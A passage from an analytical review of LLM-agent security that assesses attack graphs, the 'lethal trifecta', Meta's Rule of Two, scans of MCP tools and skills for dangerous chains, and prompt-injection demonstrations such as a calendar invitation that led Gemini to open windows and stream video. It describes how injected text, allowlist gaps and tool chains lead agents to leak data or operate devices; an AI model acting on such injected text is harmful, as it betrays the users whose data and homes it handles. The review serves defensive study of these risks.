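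Multiplication causes a different error when several conditions depend on the same earlier step. The paper's second example is an email responder, in which an orchestrator agent assigns work to four others. The rule for the final leak requires that an attacker can mislead the orchestrator, along with two other conclusions that depend on this one. Through all these dependencies, the orchestrator's score enters the product four times. If an attacker can mislead the orchestrator half the time, its score contributes 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, instead of 0.5, which alone makes the path's score eight times too low.

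ATAG also scores each agent by multiplying its number of connections by the relevant attack success rate. This is a crude measure of impact, because a link to a calculator counts as much as a link to a payroll system.

### Evidence for ATAG

Every agent in both applications ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, little more than one record per version. The records came from three papers and the team's own tests. Two of the papers are about jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules, so they contain little about tools. ATAG will find no attack path through an agent whose model nobody has tested, because the database has no records for that model, and an analyst could mistake this lack of data for safety.

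Gandhi and colleagues wrote ATAG's rules to describe the attacks they demonstrated, so it was almost guaranteed to capture all of them, as they report. The email rules follow the demonstration especially closely. The team first got the application to reveal its internal instructions, then used what they had learned to extract private mail, and the rule for the mail leak requires the instructions to leak first. The graph can't show whether an attacker needs that step, so a defender who relied on the graph might protect the instructions and wrongly conclude that the mailbox was safe.

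The paper therefore shows that MulVAL can describe attacks on agents. Finding out whether ATAG can predict them would take a blind test like the one Sommestad and Sandström ran on MulVAL. The rule writers would have to finalize their rules and database before seeing the test applications, which other people would build with a range of models and tools. Analysts would draw the graphs from the configurations alone, and attackers who hadn't seen the graphs would then try to cause the harmful results. The comparison should count both the successful attacks missing from the graphs and the predicted attacks that the attackers couldn't carry out.

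Dehghantanha's survey would supply many of the testing details. It recommends giving each kind of attack the same number of attempts, for example 100, and resetting the agent between attempts. It says testers should define success beforehand and judge it from file changes and network records, never from the agent's account, and that people should check 10–20% of the automatic verdicts. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, the survey also suggests counting an attack as successful if any of several runs succeeds.

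A blind test would also need to compare the graph with a simpler method, such as a short checklist. A graph takes considerable work to build, so it should find problems that the checklist misses.

### Five reference paths

A larger set of rules would need a broader source than two staged attacks. Dehghantanha's survey, published in March 2026, describes five reference paths that could serve as templates:

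| Path | Route | Why it is hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A user's prompt leads the model to misuse a tool | An attacker can keep trying over several turns |
| P2 | Text in a web page, file or email leads the model to misuse a tool | The text may arrive days before it takes effect, out of the user's sight |
| P3 | One tool creates the conditions for misusing another | Each step can look harmless by itself |
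| P4 | Hostile text enters a document store, and a later question retrieves it | Nothing happens until somebody asks a relevant question |
| P5 | A compromised agent passes instructions to other agents | The instructions can spread in a few steps if agents can't verify who sent a message |

Real attacks can combine these paths. The attack on the trip planner began with a tampered request, used text on a web page and then spread from one agent to the next, so it had elements of P1, P2 and P5. ATAG's published rules have no counterpart to P3 because they don't use the facts about tools.

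Tool-by-tool review is more likely to miss P3 than any other path. P3 appears in four of the eight rows in the survey's table of entry points, more than any other path. But the survey's description of P3 cites no study, and its diagram of representative paths omits P3. Dehghantanha says the five paths capture most observed exploits but gives no count. The evidence on attacks between agents is also thin. The survey grades most of the work on defending against them as preprint quality, and *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls research on such risks "largely exploratory".

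The survey also proposes measuring privilege-escalation distance, the number of steps on the shortest route from any untrusted input to any privileged action. Dehghantanha interprets a longer distance as more barriers for an attacker. This is helpful only if the barriers are about equally strong. By this measure, a four-step route would look safer than a two-step route even if each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time (66% overall) and each of the two succeeds 10% of the time (1% overall).

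### Catalogues of possible edges

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the main risks to applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the top three for 2026, in order, as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs. It was sixth in the 2025 list, whose numbering Dehghantanha uses. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity called the 2026 list the first edition to compare the community's ranking with a large body of incident data. He also said that expert opinion and the incident data matched most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells security for agents, so it benefits from that finding.

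These entries describe different parts of a graph. Prompt injection is a step, disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a set of permissions that makes other steps possible. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a separate list for agents, which is just as mixed. Tool misuse is a step, cascading failures describe how harm spreads, and rogue agents are a starting point that needs no attacker. An analyst can use both lists to check whether a graph is missing a kind of risk, but would have to sort the entries before turning them into rules.

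ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE, is closer to what an attack graph needs. Most of its entries are techniques, or actions an attacker can take for a stated purpose. MITRE's October 2025 release notes, *Updates* (2025), list new techniques for agents, including collecting credentials from an agent's configuration and sending data out through a tool call. Zenity, which helped develop them, explains that such a tool call can look legitimate because the data travels inside an ordinary action, such as updating a customer record.

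Gandhi and colleagues point out that ATLAS doesn't specify which model versions a technique works on or how an attacker carries it out. To turn a technique into a rule, an analyst also has to state the conditions it requires. For example, sending data out through a tool call works for an outside attacker only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the agent can read something confidential, and one of its tools can send data to a place the attacker can see.

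For its February 2026 report on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant, MITRE (2026) matched reported incidents to ATLAS techniques and combined them into a graph of attack pathways. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says the team used the graph to deduce "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers rely. These resemble step A in the earlier example, which both paths shared. But a graph based on incidents contains only the routes that somebody has found and reported, so blocking a technique they all share would stop the known attacks and might leave others open.

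### The lethal trifecta

The three conditions for sending data out through a tool call are also the basis of a popular rule for checking agents without drawing a graph. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In the notation of attack graphs, the leak is an AND node:

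leak = untrusted content AND private data AND external communication

Each of the three conditions is therefore a cut set by itself. The rule is useful because it applies to the whole combination of tools. Willison noted that vendors had fixed most of the reported leaks in their own products, usually by blocking the outgoing route, but that they can't protect a user who combines tools from different sources. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's MCP server could read public comments, read private code and publish changes.

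The best condition to remove depends on the task. A mail assistant can't avoid untrusted content. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode that removes access to the user's accounts, which suits general research but not managing a calendar. Willison generally recommends cutting external communication, because an agent can still do much of its work without it. OpenAI took this approach in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in June 2026 that limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledged that hostile text can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate.

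External communication is harder to cut than it looks in the formula, because it is an OR node with many branches. An agent can send data by email, by requesting a web address, or by displaying an image that loads from an outside server. The cut works only if it closes every branch. Defenders often try to close them with a list of approved addresses, but a single bad entry can leave a branch open. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a case from September 2025 in which Salesforce's list still contained a domain whose registration had expired. Security researchers registered the domain and showed that Salesforce's agent could leak customer data to it. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from creating links to untrusted addresses.

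Claude's tool for reading web pages had a similar gap. Anthropic had restricted the tool to addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, but the tool also accepted links from pages it had already read. A researcher used this exception to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files passes the test if the files aren't confidential and it can't send anything out, but a hostile message could still lead it to delete the files.

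### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover this kind of harm. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these in a session, Meta says, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as approval by a person. Meta illustrates the options with an assistant that manages a mailbox:

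| Properties kept | How the assistant works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The model makes a mistake, or an attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
| A and C | It runs in a test environment with no sensitive data | It damages or misuses whatever it can still reach |
| A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | It gives the user a false summary, or the person approves a draft without reading it |

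Meta acknowledges several of these remaining risks, including mistakes by the model, false information in its answers and careless approval. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

An agent may also change from one pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, it browses the web without access to internal systems, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gains that access. The order matters because any hostile text from the web is still in the prompt. For the same reason, Meta requires a new session to start with an empty prompt. But an empty prompt doesn't help if the agent then loads hostile text from saved memory or a file. OWASP's list for agents and Dehghantanha's survey both treat poisoned memory as a separate danger.

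Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers changes an agent makes as well as data it leaks, but he objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that untrusted text could lead an agent with A and C to make damaging changes even without access to anything private. He wrote that adding an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

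Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can therefore change only systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as those in a tightly restricted sandbox. Meta also replaced the label "safe" with "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's definition resolves the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. Under it, a tool that can delete company records has both B and C, even if it can't read them. To classify a tool, an analyst must find out which systems it can change and how much each one matters, which is much of the work of drawing an attack graph. The definition also covers only the user's security. Meta's example of an agent with A and C is a research assistant that can fill in forms on any website, and an attacker could use it to bother other people.

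Both rules can miss a dangerous agent, such as Gandhi and colleagues' trip planner. It reads untrusted web pages and sends requests to the internet, but apart from the user's request it has no private data and no access to sensitive systems. It therefore passes both rules, but in the staged attack it directed a traveller to a dangerous place. Meta classes misinformation as a lower-consequence outcome of prompt injection, which seems wrong for a person who follows the itinerary. The email responder has all three properties, so either rule would have flagged it in about a minute without a graph. ATAG's graph adds a record of which agent each step goes through.

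### Whether the cuts are still needed

The Rule of Two relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties. Anthropic had earlier reported how often users approve requests, but not how many harmful requests got through. It tested this in a study published in August 2026. According to Willison, the study covered 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode, in which software makes these decisions instead of the user, would have blocked 89%. Anthropic makes auto mode and had just made it the default on most plans, so it had an interest in the comparison. Even so, the low refusal rate casts doubt on any design that depends on people reading every request. Meta is also researching whether oversight agents could take over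 some of the checking.

Anthropic has also challenged the assumption behind both rules, which is that untrusted text will sometimes take control of an agent. It commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that auto mode could catch a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of a project.

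The result is impressive, but 720 attempts are too few to rule out a low rate of failure. If they were all independent, a true attack success rate of up to about 0.4% would still be consistent with no successes, at the 95% confidence level. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to give the same result, the 72 scenarios are the better sample size, and the limit rises to about 4%. Even at 0.4%, an outsider who made 100 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. That is enough reason to keep restricting where an agent can send data if it reads strangers' mail and has access to private files.

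## Scans of published tools and the chains they can form

ATAG's published rules cannot show how an attack might move from one tool to another. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the code of published tools for such routes. Their program, SCAN-MCP, examined 10,121 MCP servers offering 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports of security flaws. Of these, 8,422 (31%) describe tool chains, in which causing harm requires two or more tools from the same server.

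Nobody has tested most of these reports, and studies of published tools use "chain" to mean several different things. Suppose an agent has one tool that reads private files and another that sends mail. Being able to send mail is a capability. Together the two tools form a possible chain, because the text of a file could end up in a message. The chain is confirmed once a tester has run both tools and received the file. It is a chain in real use only if this has happened to somebody's agent outside a test. The studies count anywhere from hundreds to millions of capabilities and possible chains. The confirmed chains number a few dozen, and no study counts chains in real use.

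### How SCAN-MCP finds a chain

Ordinary code analysis traces the calls between functions. Tools on an MCP server usually do not call each other, because the model links them at run time through the prompt, a file or a browser session. SCAN-MCP therefore works out what each tool does from its code and then reconstructs the links between tools.

SCAN-MCP first finds the code behind each tool name, which is difficult because servers use many programming languages and register tools in several ways. A language model proposes a function, and SCAN-MCP accepts it only if the function exists at the location the model gave and the surrounding code links it to the tool. For 9,654 tools (11%), no proposed function met both conditions, so they were excluded from the analysis. For the rest, SCAN-MCP collects the function and any code in the same project that it calls.

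The language model then describes every tool in the same form, with a short summary, a list of sources and a list of sinks. A source is where data comes in, such as a user's input or a file. A sink is an effect, such as writing a file, contacting another computer or running a command. The types of source and sink come from a fixed list, so SCAN-MCP can compare a tool written in Python with one written in TypeScript.

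To draw the graph, SCAN-MCP asks the model whether each ordered pair of tools on a server has either of two relations. One is data flow, where something the first tool produces could become the second tool's input, as when one tool saves a report and another prints saved reports. The other is enablement, where the first tool creates a condition the second needs, as when one tool logs in and another reads the account. SCAN-MCP adds an edge between the tools if the model finds either relation.

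Fixed rules then determine which routes through the graph are candidates. A route must start at a tool that takes in untrusted data and end at one that can harm the server or expose data to a network. It must also include at least one data-flow edge, visit no tool twice, and contain at most four tools. The four-tool limit keeps the search manageable, since a server with 22 tools has 462 ordered pairs but 175,560 ordered sequences of four. Most servers have fewer than ten tools, and SCAN-MCP rejected 79% of the links it considered in a sample of 100 servers.

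For each surviving candidate, the model writes a test plan and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file. The candidate then becomes one of the 27,123 reports, although no one has run the tools.

Zha and colleagues estimate that matching all 90,200 tools to their code would take one machine about ten and a half days and cost $631 in model fees, so a marketplace could afford to repeat the analysis when a server changes.

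### What the analysts confirmed

To check the reports' accuracy, the team randomly sampled 100 servers, balanced by marketplace and programming language, for which SCAN-MCP had produced 150 reports. Analysts set up each server in an isolated virtual machine, ran the tools and looked for the predicted effect. They confirmed 124 reports (83%), including 105 of the 130 about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains. Testing some of the other 26 required logins or storage services that the analysts did not have, so those reports may still be correct.

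A supposed chain can turn out to be an ordinary flaw in its last tool. If that tool can delete any file by itself, the earlier tools add nothing, and a tool-by-tool review could have found the problem. The team therefore reran only the final tool of each of the 19 confirmed chains, with the same starting state and privileges, and tried valid, repeated and encoded inputs. The final tool alone never reproduced the effect. An input they did not try might still have worked, but this is good evidence that the earlier tools mattered. It also gives some support to path P3 in Dehghantanha's survey, where one tool creates the conditions for misusing another.

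One class of confirmed chain got past a filter because the filter covered only its own tool's input, not material created by another tool on the server. Another class let a website receive a private file through a set of browser tools. The browser project's maintainers first called that report out of scope, but about two weeks later they fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handles file locations. It took an analysis of several tools to show that this one needed the change.

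The analysts confirmed the 19 chains by calling the tools themselves, without a model deciding what to do, and they assumed the attacker is a person who can already use the server's tools. This shows that the tools permit each sequence, but not that an agent would carry it out after reading a stranger's email.

The comparison with other methods shows what the analysis of links adds, and what SCAN-MCP's own filters take away:

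| Method, on the same 100 servers | Single-tool reports confirmed | Chain reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, a rule-based scanner | 27 of 141 | None reported |
| AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from Tencent | 70 of 191 | None reported |
| A language model given the raw code | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 |
| SCAN-MCP without its filters | 141 of 423 | 27 of 96 |
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 |

Semgrep and AI-Infra-Guard examine one tool at a time, so they could not have reported a chain. SCAN-MCP's filters, which discard proposed findings without enough support in the code, raised its accuracy from 32% to 83% but also removed 44 genuine findings, eight of them chains. Including those eight, the 100 servers had at least 27 working chains, though the total is unknown. The filtered list is clearly better for a maintainer with limited time, but the longer list may be worth the extra checking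 for someone building an attack graph, where missing edges do the most harm.

The 95% success rate comes from only 20 reports and can't be reliably applied to all 8,422 chain reports. Even if the 20 reports were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. They were not independent, because the 19 confirmed chains came from just nine servers.

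The sample also seems to differ from the full collection. SCAN-MCP produced 83 chain reports per 100 servers overall, but only 20 for the 100 servers that the analysts checked. This is partly because servers with 50 or more tools account for 31% of all chain reports but none of those in the sample. Without those servers' reports, the full collection still has about 58 per 100 servers, so a limited number of other servers presumably produce many reports each. Longer chains, which have more steps that can fail, are also more common in the full collection, where four-tool chains make up 26% of chain reports, compared with 15% in the sample.

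The total also includes repetition. When Zha and colleagues grouped the 8,422 chain reports by final tool and type of flaw, they got 6,848 groups. They have not established how many separate defects these groups represent, and they present the full count as a signal of risk, not a measure of how common vulnerabilities are.

### Chains across servers

SCAN-MCP draws a separate graph for each server, so it cannot find a chain from one company's mail tool to another's. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied such chains in *Parasites in the Toolchain*. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers and looked for the three capabilities in Willison's lethal trifecta: taking in outside text, reading private data and sending data out.

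A language model and human reviewers first judged the study's tools by their descriptions and flagged 5,666 of them, or 46%, as risky. The team then asked an agent in Cursor, a code editor, to use each flagged tool by name, and checked the logs to see whether the tool did what its description suggested. Only 1,062 did, which is the 8.7% that the study reports.

The 4,604 tools in between were not all false alarms. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain, for example because they required a credit card or a company login. Some needed other software that was costly to set up, and some did not run reliably. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many tools failed for each reason. The share of tools that have one of the three capabilities is therefore probably between 8.7% and 46%.

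Both figures count capabilities. Zhao and colleagues call the 1,062 tools exploitable, but a file reader with no flaw of its own could qualify just by reading a file when asked, as it is designed to do.

The possible chains depend on which capabilities are available together. Of the servers, 370 (27%) had at least one of the 1,062 tools, but only two had all three capabilities, so someone who connects a single server is unlikely to get all three. Across all the servers, 487 tools take in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 send data out. There are more than 37 million ways to choose one of each, but that number is nearly meaningless as a measure of risk because no agent has all those tools.

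SCAN-MCP found 19 chains on nine out of 100 servers, while Zhao and colleagues found few servers with a complete set. The two results are compatible because SCAN-MCP also counts running commands and damaging files as harms, and its attacker can call the tools without planting text for the agent to find.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten chains of popular tools with a model in control. Nine chains combined tools at random from different servers, and the tenth used tools from a single server. In each trial, a user asked the agent to fetch content that contained hostile instructions. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once in ten trials, but only 36 of the 100 trials caused a leak. One chain leaked data in eight trials, and another never did. The team thinks the failed chain's tools were too unrelated for the model to connect them, though they offered this explanation after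 seeing the result.

The choice of model made an even larger difference. In tests of one chain with five agent programs and three styles of hostile text, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 attempts, and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. The tools were the same each time, so a graph built only from them would have shown the same path for all four models. An analyst also needs to know which model will read the text to estimate how likely the path is to succeed. All four models date from 2025, and the test did not adapt its hostile texts when a model refused.

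The agents in these tests did not ask a person for permission. Many people use agents this way. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures showing that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users approve every action automatically.

*MCPHunt* (2026) also tested chains across servers. It gave agents eight MCP servers, including ones for files, version history, a database, web requests and a browser, and measured whether data crossed from one server to another when it should not. With GPT-5.4, between 19% and 27% of results were unsafe in three setups that contained risky data. In harmless setups, the rate was zero for every model. The three risky setups used different sets of tasks, so little can be concluded from the differences between their rates. The results do show that an agent can carry data between servers, which SCAN-MCP's separate graphs cannot represent.

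### A perfect detection rate

An attack graph is built from tools' capabilities, so a program that reliably detects them would be useful. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports a 100% detection rate for one such program, mcp-sec-audit. It searches a server's code and tool descriptions for words and patterns that suggest particular capabilities, and it can also run the server in a sandbox and monitor what it does.

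The 100% detection rate comes from a test on 491 poisoned tool descriptions, which contain instructions meant to mislead an agent. The program detected 367 of them, or 75%. The 100% rate excludes the other 124 because they did not contain the indicators the program looks for, so it is close to true by definition.

Although all 491 examples came from a collection of attacks, mcp-sec-audit rated 92% of them as low risk and the rest as medium. Huang and colleagues suggest using it to stop a software update automatically when the risk is critical, but that setting would have let every example through.

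A smaller test used nine servers that other developers had made vulnerable on purpose. The search for patterns in code flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it does not yet support JavaScript. The sandbox test flagged all nine. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score of 60.7, even though their flaws ranged from a misleading name to outdated components. The monitor was probably reacting to something these servers had in common rather than to their individual flaws.

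Huang and colleagues did not report testing mcp-sec-audit on any safe servers, so there is no false-alarm rate to tell an administrator how much to trust an alarm. A program that flagged every server would also have caught nine out of nine. mcp-sec-audit also checks only for capabilities, so even a perfect result would not show whether the tools can form chains.

### Pairs of skills that pass alone

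A registry could check skills for dangerous combinations before anyone installs them. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Safe Skills Collide* with 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a registry for the OpenClaw agent. They searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or using passwords. They also listed ten forbidden combinations, each of two or three capabilities. For example, reading files and sending data over a network together count as a possible data leak.

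Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden pattern on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 possible pairs. When Wang and colleagues combined the capabilities in each pair, 47,075 pairs (22%) matched at least one forbidden pattern that a review of single skills would have missed.

Most of the matches are false positives. The search matches words as well as code, so a skill whose instructions say "no API keys needed" can count as one that uses passwords. To measure the errors, the team drew 20 matches for each of the ten patterns. Two language models judged all 200, and then a person reviewed them. After weighting the results by how common each pattern is, the team estimated that 18% of the matches were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 27%.

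That percentage applies to matches rather than pairs, and one pair can match several patterns. The 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 matches, of which about 14,400 would be real at this rate. If a pair's matches tend to be all real or all false, about 4% of the 211,575 pairs are risky. The share cannot be above 6.8% on the same estimate, because every risky pair has at least one real match.

These estimates depend on few judgments. Possible data leaks make up 43% of all matches, and the reviewer accepted only two of the 20 in the sample. The reviewer also saw both models' verdicts before deciding, and agreed with them in all 159 cases where the models agreed with each other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the result, and call for a second reviewer who doesn't see the verdicts.

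Even 4% of pairs could affect many users. Someone who picked ten of the 651 skills at random would have 45 pairs, of which nearly two would be risky on average. The estimate also leaves out the 869 skills that failed alone. Pairs that include at least one of them make up more than 80% of all possible pairs in the collection, and some of those skills have a dangerous combination on their own.

Network access is the obvious capability to restrict. Seven of the ten patterns involve sending data out, and the share of flagged pairs falls by 92% if the search ignores that capability. This agrees with Willison's advice to restrict external communication first. Network access alone is not a complete cut set, because the remaining patterns include ways to damage or take over the user's own computer.

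Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs whenever someone installs a skill and compares it with those already installed. The check takes less than a millisecond. But at the current accuracy, about four in five of its matches would be wrong, and users who already approve most permission prompts would probably learn to ignore it.

The team also tested whether models would carry out one of the patterns, which involves downloading outside software and running it. When asked directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the whole sequence of commands in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 went only as far as the download in eight trials and refused once, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

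These trials cannot show that the pair of skills was responsible, because the Claude models had a command-line tool that could do everything without either skill. A separate control kept the request the same and changed the skills in the prompt. Six models from other companies agreed to the request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with the flagged pair, so installing the flagged pair did not make them more willing. This control measured willingness and not ability, because the models had no tools to call. SCAN-MCP's control did measure ability, and it found that the earlier tools were necessary. The skills study projected some 8,600 risky pairs but confirmed no chain that needed both skills.

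### What people install together

A scan of a registry gives an unpopular tool the same weight as one that millions of people use. Weighting tools by installation count would correct for this, and the counts suggest that many possible chains affect almost nobody. Wang and colleagues describe a popular notes skill with about 1,300 installations. Statistics were available for 62 of its potential partners for the download pattern, and 49 of those had fewer than ten installations each.

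*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 131,727 active code projects related to MCP. To exclude toys and experiments, the study required projects to meet at least one of three conditions, which were three stars from other users, three contributors or 50 recorded changes. Only a quarter of the projects met any of them, and 3,703 met all three.

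Weighting tools by use can also make the risk look greater. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools and matched about a fifth of the servers to download figures. Tools that change something outside the agent made up 36% of the tools but 65% of the downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, accounted for 14% of tools and 45% of downloads. One such tool can supply several capabilities, so the agents people set up may be more powerful than one would expect from the average published tool.

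Official servers from companies such as Google and GitHub have fewer than 5% of the tools in Stein's collection but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A confirmed chain between two of these servers would matter more than thousands of possible chains between servers that nobody has installed. Popular servers can also have tools with risky capabilities. Of the 370 servers on which Zhao and colleagues found such tools, 82 had at least 100 stars.

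Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. They include automatic installations on temporary machines but leave out servers that run online and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. They also do not show whether an agent ever called the tool.

The larger gap is that counts for single servers don't show which ones people combine. If two servers are each on 10% of computers, anywhere from zero to 10% of computers could have both. The share would be 1% if people chose the servers independently, but they don't. A programmer who needs one development tool probably needs others, and tools that work well together are also the most likely to form a chain. Zhao and colleagues' failed test, which used three unrelated tools, slightly supports that idea.

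Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) published data in *MCP-Eco* that could help show which servers are used together. They collected 9,200 entries from configuration files, in which software projects list the MCP servers their agents should connect to. They matched 5,975 of these entries to known servers, which gave 5,138 different links between a project and a server. A project with several links shows a combination of servers that somebody chose, although the links themselves are not pairs of tools. Tounoussi and colleagues leave the analysis of these combinations to others.

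Researchers could answer this question by drawing one graph for each project, covering all the servers on its list, and then testing the chains that occur in the most projects. This would replace the 37 million arbitrary combinations with a much shorter list of combinations that projects actually list. However, the data covers only public projects, and nobody has checked how accurately the entries match the servers. A listed server may also never run, or may run only in sessions where the others are switched off.

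Such a study would also need to use current tools. SCAN-MCP's collection dates from April to July 2025. By October 2026, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) had counted 124,267 servers and extracted more than 1.3 million tools from their code. SCAN-MCP's 90,200 tools are about 7% of that number, and the collection in *Parasites in the Toolchain* is less than 1%.

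Tang and colleagues also found that 98.5% of tools have at least one alternative that does the same job. For example, 18 tools send email through Gmail. Switching to another tool may break a chain that depends on a programming error in one of them. But if the chain requires only the ability to send mail, any of the 18 will work, so the user has to restrict where mail can go or remove another part of the chain.

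Even a graph of each user's exact tools would show only which chains are possible. The evidence that a chain has been used is in the harness's records of which tools ran, in what order and with what data. Those records are mostly private, and some defences that act while an agent is running may stop a chain before it finishes.

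## Demonstrations with connected devices

The tool chains in these scans end in a file, a message or a command on a computer. If someone has connected an agent to a boiler, a car or a factory valve, a chain can instead end with the agent operating that device. Physical effects are often harder to undo than the loss of a file, which a user can restore from a backup. If an agent opens a window and a burglar gets in, closing the window doesn't recover what was stolen.

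Many devices also can't verify that the owner intended a command. A smart lock typically checks only that the command comes from the owner's account, and the owner's agent holds that account's credentials. If a stranger's email misleads the agent into sending an unlock command, such a lock will accept it.

Devices also bring information in. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, notes that an attacker can reach a robot's model through any of the robot's sensors, including its cameras and microphones. *RIPA* (2026) found that robot controllers acted on false distance readings, which suggests that they didn't check those readings against other sensors or earlier readings. In an attack graph, a camera is therefore an entry point for an outsider as well as a tool for the agent.

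### From a calendar invitation to a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that a stranger could operate devices in a home through text read by an AI assistant. They attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker knows the victim's email address and sends an invitation, email or shared document containing hostile text. After reading it, the assistant opened an apartment's windows and turned on its boiler and lights. On Android phones, the assistant could also open other apps, and in one test it joined a Zoom call that streamed video of the user to the attacker. Other attacks deleted calendar events and leaked the user's location and the titles of meetings and emails.

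The paper lists 14 scenarios, and the team says it filmed all of them. However, the text describes phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of other tests, and relies on an earlier demonstration for the disinformation scenario. The paper doesn't report how many attempts each scenario took, so it gives no attack success rates.

Google had designed Gemini to keep its agents for services such as Calendar and Home separate. Only a central orchestrator can start them, and each agent's working context is private, but its output goes to the orchestrator. The calendar agent's output included the titles of invitations, which outsiders can write. The orchestrator did not keep this data separate from its instructions, so it followed the text in the titles as if it came from the user and called the home agent with the user's permissions. The calendar and home agents both worked as designed, so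 reviewing each one separately could have missed the problem.

Nassi and colleagues drew an attack graph in which hostile text enters the assistant's context before any of the harms occur. Blocking that step would break every path, but no known defence against prompt injection is completely reliable. A defender therefore also needs to block the paths closer to the devices.

Google made such a cut after the team reported the attacks in February 2025. It now requires the user's explicit approval for risky operations, including device control and actions that cross from one application to another. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and hostile instructions. Google says it reran the original scenarios with many variations and confirmed that the defences worked, but it gives no figures. Its statement calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the attacks had opened real windows.

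### What the risk ratings measure

Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario with a method adapted from a car industry security standard. The impact rating reflects the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. The likelihood rating is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3, for the equipment, skill, knowledge and preparation time an attacker needs, how often the opportunity arises, and what the user has to do. By the paper's definitions, most scenarios average about 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely".

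These scores measure how easy an attack is, so an attack can count as "very likely" even if nobody has tried it outside a test. Opening the windows received the highest overall rating, critical, because someone could photograph the user at home. The risk of burglary was rated severe, one level lower, and operating the boiler or the lights was rated a high risk.

The paper's summary rates 73% of the threats as high to critical, but its list has 10 of 14, or 71%. A figure of 73% would fit 11 of 15, perhaps because the team counted video streaming twice, once for invitations and once for emails.

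The team also estimated, but did not test, that a combination of defences would reduce the risk from the windows to medium. The estimate assumes that an attacker would then need expert skills, a cluster of specialised processors, months of preparation and detailed knowledge of the defences. Those assumptions give an average likelihood of 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If ordinary technical skills were enough, the average would be 1.33 and the risk would be high again. This is plausible, because attackers who adapt their methods have often beaten published defences.

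### Text in a robot's view

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether printed notes could mislead a robot. The researchers photographed a real robot's workspace with different notes on the table, then asked three models to plan a sorting task from the photographs. The robot arm never carried out the plans. Hostile notes produced the plan the attacker wanted in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, while a harmless note never produced it.

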